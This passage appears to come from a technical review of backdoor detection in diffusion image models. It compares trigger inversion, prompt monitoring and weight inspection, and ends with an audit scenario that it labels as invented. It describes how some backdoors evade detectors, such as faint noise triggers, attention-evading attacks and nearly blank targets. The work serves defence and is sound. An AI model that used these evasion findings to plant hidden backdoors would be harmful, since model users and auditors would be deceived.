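Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, objected to the fixed value of $\lambda$. The network learns to predict the noise minus some multiple $d(t)$ of the trigger, and this multiple depends on the attack. For TrojDiff it is zero. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so TERD removes the unknown term by running the network on two different noises and subtracting:

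$$\left[F(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1\right]-\left[F(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2\right]\approx 0$$

Here $F$ is the network's prediction, and $x_t(\epsilon_1,r)$ is an input built from the noise $\epsilon_1$ and the candidate trigger $r$. The term $-d(t)\,r$ appears in both brackets and cancels. The search also rewards larger patterns so that it doesn't return zero. It then refines its first estimate with a ten-step run of the sampler.

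TERD also tests the trigger instead of the images, since a backdoor with many targets need not produce identical images. It measures how far the recovered trigger moves the noise from its normal distribution. If the trigger leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, this distance is $r_i^2/2$ for each value $r_i$ in the pattern. A trigger of 0.5 everywhere gives 0.125 everywhere, so the mean is 0.125 and the variance is zero. A patch of 2 covering 5% of the image gives a similar mean, 0.1, but a variance of 0.19. TERD flags a model if either the mean or the variance is unusually high, so it can detect both uniform triggers and small patches. In clean models, the search tends to recover a trigger near zero.

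In the main test, on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, TERD classified every model correctly. With only 100 clean models tested, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train such a model. When Mo and colleagues ran Elijah's trained classifier on TrojDiff models, it put every model in the same class, whether clean or backdoored.

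A third method, *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), needs no assumption about how the trigger shifts the noise. It searches for the pattern that makes the generated images most alike, as judged by a pretrained image encoder. Clean models have such patterns too. Jiang and colleagues call them natural triggers, and they resemble the natural backdoor features that Wang and colleagues found in CLIP. Natural triggers usually produce a plain black picture or random noise, while an attacker presumably wants a recognisable image. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises pictures with extremely low or high entropy, which here measures how varied the pixel values are. It flags the model if at least half of the images are near-duplicates.

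On 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, Diff-Cleanse was 97% accurate for one group of VillanDiffusion models and 100% accurate for the rest. Without the entropy penalty, which looks like a minor correction, accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack. This suggests that a backdoor with a nearly blank target could be harder to detect.

The same experiments suggest that a backdoor in a diffusion model may be fairly separable from normal denoising, but hard to locate from weights and clean data alone. Adversarial neuron pruning had damaged normal denoising along with the backdoor, which suggested that the two shared neurons. But Jiang and colleagues removed backdoors by pruning only 1% to 2% of channels, chosen for their response to the recovered trigger, and then retraining briefly. A pruning method that didn't use the trigger had to remove 7% to 13%.

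Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, returned to Elijah's shift and extended it to the first 50 denoising steps. Their detector, PureDiffusion, needs the value of $\lambda_t$ at each step. For BadDiffusion, their result simplifies to

$$\lambda_t\approx\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big/\,\big(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}\big)$$

At the noisiest step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 and $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, so the result is about 0.5 and the value Elijah assumed was correct for that attack. PureDiffusion then refines the trigger by comparing two noises, much as TERD does, and flags a model if either the images or the trigger looks suspicious. The search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

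Truong and Le tested 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. With the attacks' usual triggers, PureDiffusion made no errors and TERD was 91% to 97% accurate. With triggers that are harder to recover, such as large stop signs and warning signs, PureDiffusion's accuracy fell to between 83% and 99%, and TERD's to between 33% and 77%. TERD raised few false alarms in this second test, but it caught only 6% of the VillanDiffusion models.

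Another of the paper's results can't be right as described. In a test with several targets, the image check passed 93.2% of clean models and the trigger check passed 98.8%. If either check can raise an alarm, the two combined can pass at most 93.2%, but the paper reports 98.9%. The combined false-positive rate must be higher than reported, unless the thresholds or the test models changed.

Published accuracies for the same detector also vary widely. On CIFAR-10 models backdoored with VillanDiffusion, Elijah scored 100% in its own paper, 62% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests and 28% in Truong and Le's. The test models and triggers differed, and each later group was promoting a rival method. The "close to 100%" figures therefore may not hold for a backdoor planted by an unknown attacker.

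The search fails completely on some triggers. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) presents an attack with a trigger so faint that the noise still looks ordinary, and compares it with UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with a similar aim. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion detected none of the models backdoored with either attack, though PureDiffusion detected every VillanDiffusion model in the same test. The result is more credible because Truong and Le developed PureDiffusion themselves and had little reason to make it look weak.

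A faint trigger doesn't necessarily leave a faint trace in the weights. These attacks fine-tune an existing model, so an inspector who has the original could compute the difference between the two models' weights. But TooBad needs less poisoned data and less training than earlier attacks, which would probably make that difference smaller.

### Recognising a triggered prompt

The inversion methods above look for patterns in the noise. When the trigger is a word or phrase, most methods instead detect it when it appears in a prompt, and they differ in which part of the model they monitor.

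T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps. When a trigger controls the image, the maps of the other words resemble the trigger's map. Dynamic Attention Analysis tracks how the maps change over the sampling steps. However, Wu and colleagues report that their BadBlocks attack evades detectors that rely on attention. NaviT2I masks parts of the prompt one at a time and measures how much the neuron activations change at the first sampling step. UFID needs only the model's output images. It generates several images from slightly altered versions of the input and checks whether they are suspiciously similar.

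*Backdoor Sentinel* measures the gap between noise predictions at neighbouring time steps, a signal it calls Temporal Noise Consistency. The detector first runs 500 clean prompts to find the mean gap $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. It flags a new prompt if the gap at any monitored step exceeds

$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

where $k_t$ varies between 2.5 and 6. A fixed value of 3 would be too strict. If the gaps followed a bell curve and the steps were independent, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed it at least once in 30 steps. The detector therefore uses a larger $k_t$ at the steps where clean prompts vary least.

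The same paper compares these signals on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 500 benign and 500 triggered prompts for each of five backdoors. Guessing would score 50%. The two versions of T2IShield averaged 54% and 57%. UFID averaged 65%, NaviT2I 75% and the new detector 86%.

The average scores obscure differences between backdoors that fit the signal each method uses. UFID scored 92% on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture, but 51% on a BadT2I backdoor that pastes in a small patch and leaves the rest of the image as varied as before. NaviT2I scored 91% on the same BadT2I backdoor but only 53% on one planted by personalising the model on a few images, probably because the disturbance came well after the first step.

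The new detector scored only 74% on EvilEdit, and failed triggers could explain this almost entirely. Elsewhere in the paper, EvilEdit's attack success rate is 46.8%. A detector that passed every benign prompt and flagged only the prompts on which the backdoor worked would score

$$\frac{100\%+46.8\%}{2}=73.4\%$$

The same explanation doesn't work for the personalised backdoor, where the detector scored 75% although the trigger succeeded 93% of the time.

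Scores were lower on newer models. The new detector averaged 79% on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion transformer, the test covered only two BadT2I backdoors. The detector scored 77% and 85% on these, using changes in the half-finished image instead of noise predictions, while NaviT2I was close to chance. Results also differ between research groups. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports 50% for NaviT2I on EvilEdit in SDXL, while Li and colleagues, who were promoting their own detector, NDDL, measured at least 84% for the same attack and model.

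The guidance scale, a common user setting, controls how strongly the sampler exaggerates the prompt's effect, and changing it also changes the noise predictions. The method's accuracy fell sharply when the clean measurements came from a different guidance scale, so the operator needs a separate set of clean measurements for each scale.

The other experiment tested whether a backdoor could avoid the monitored steps. BadT2I backdoors trained only on the less noisy 40% of time steps never worked, while those trained only on the noisier 60% worked every time. At least for BadT2I, this supports the idea in *STEDiff* that some time steps matter much more than others for planting a backdoor.

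### When the auditor can't have the weights

*Backdoor Sentinel* also objects to requiring access to the weights. The auditor in its scenario is a government agency or a platform that offers many companies' models, and the companies refuse to hand over their weights because they are trade secrets. Judging only the finished images would take too much computing and reveal too little. As a compromise, the paper proposes a contract under which the company supplies the noise predictions recorded while its model runs.

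The objection is sound for commercial services, where none of the methods in the earlier sections would work, but not for a checkpoint on a public hub, where anyone can download the weights. The compromise also relies on the company to record its logs honestly. The paper suggests processing them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that releases only the verdict. This protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't prove that the logs came from the model that customers use. The logs also reveal a backdoor only if somebody has already entered the trigger.

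The table sets these methods beside weight inspection. The step counts come from *Backdoor Sentinel*, whose sampler takes 50 steps to make one image.

| Method | Access needed | Needs a triggered input? | Computing cost | Attacks covered | Verdict concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inspection | Weights, usually with the base model | No | A few seconds per adapter for TokenScanner | Attacks that leave a distinctive change in the weights inspected | Model |
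| Trigger inversion (Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse, PureDiffusion) | Full model, to compute gradients | No, the search constructs one | 40 seconds for PureDiffusion, 11 to 24 minutes for TERD | Noise patterns that the search can recover | Model (TERD also judges inputs) |
| T2IShield | Cross-attention maps | Yes | 50 steps per prompt | Text triggers that dominate the attention maps | Input |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | Yes | About 7 steps per prompt | Text triggers that act at the first step | Input |
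| UFID | Inputs and finished images | Yes | About 200 steps per prompt | Targets that fill the picture | Input |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Noise predictions and clean prompts | Yes | About 8 steps per prompt | Text triggers that disturb the monitored steps | Input |

### Auditing a downloaded checkpoint

Suppose a design company wants to offer its customers a checkpoint from a public hub. The uploader describes it as Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on watercolours. Each step below uses a method from the literature, but no published test covers the whole procedure, and the findings are invented.

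To verify the model's origin, the company downloads the base model from its original publisher, checks the hash and asks the uploader whether there were any intermediate versions. It loads the new weights with its own code instead of the uploader's, which disables a backdoor that needs a hidden time-step offset. A matching hash shows only that nobody altered the file after publication, so the company would miss a backdoor that the uploader planted before publishing or unknowingly inherited from someone else's model.

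Subtracting the base model's weights from the file's shows that the text encoder and the image autoencoder are unchanged, so all the changes are in the U-Net. If the base is clean, this rules out Rickrolling, an attack that alters the text encoder. The comparison can't show whether the changes to the U-Net do anything besides produce watercolours.

The company uses weight statistics to decide what to examine. It compares each layer's change with the same layer's change in several clean fine-tunes and finds an unusually large change in one block. It then scans the vocabulary for the words that the changed key and value matrices respond to most. Four of the top five concern painting, and the fifth is "lighthouse". Staff generate a few dozen pictures of lighthouses with both the new model and the base, using the same starting noise. A logo that appears only in the new model's pictures would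 confirm a backdoor. If the lighthouses look normal, the training set most likely contained many of them. This step would miss a trigger that depends on a combination of ideas, like SemBD's, and it can't find a trigger pattern in the starting noise because no word corresponds to one.

To attempt trigger inversion, the company fixes a neutral prompt and searches for a noise pattern that makes every picture alike. It runs the same search on the base model and the clean fine-tunes, because clean models have natural triggers and the published false-positive rates come from models that take no prompt. A pattern that produces the same recognisable image only in the suspect model would be strong evidence of a backdoor. The search would miss faint triggers like TooBad's, and all text triggers. It may also be unnecessary if the company's own server generates the starting noise and customers can't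 upload images to edit, because an outsider then has no obvious way to insert a noise trigger.

The company can monitor the prompts customers send. Before launch, it records the noise predictions for 500 clean prompts at every guidance scale it offers. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of prompts and customers send 1,000 a day, staff have about 30 false alarms to review, and they can compare each picture with the base model's version. A real alarm gives them a prompt that contains the trigger, which they lacked until then. The repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* writes 100 variations on one such prompt and retrains the model for 50 steps, which takes about three minutes on an A100. Across four backdoors, it reduced the average attack success rate from 85% to 1.5%. Monitoring can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, and it would miss triggers that barely disturb the noise predictions.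 On the personalised backdoor, the detector misjudged one prompt in four.
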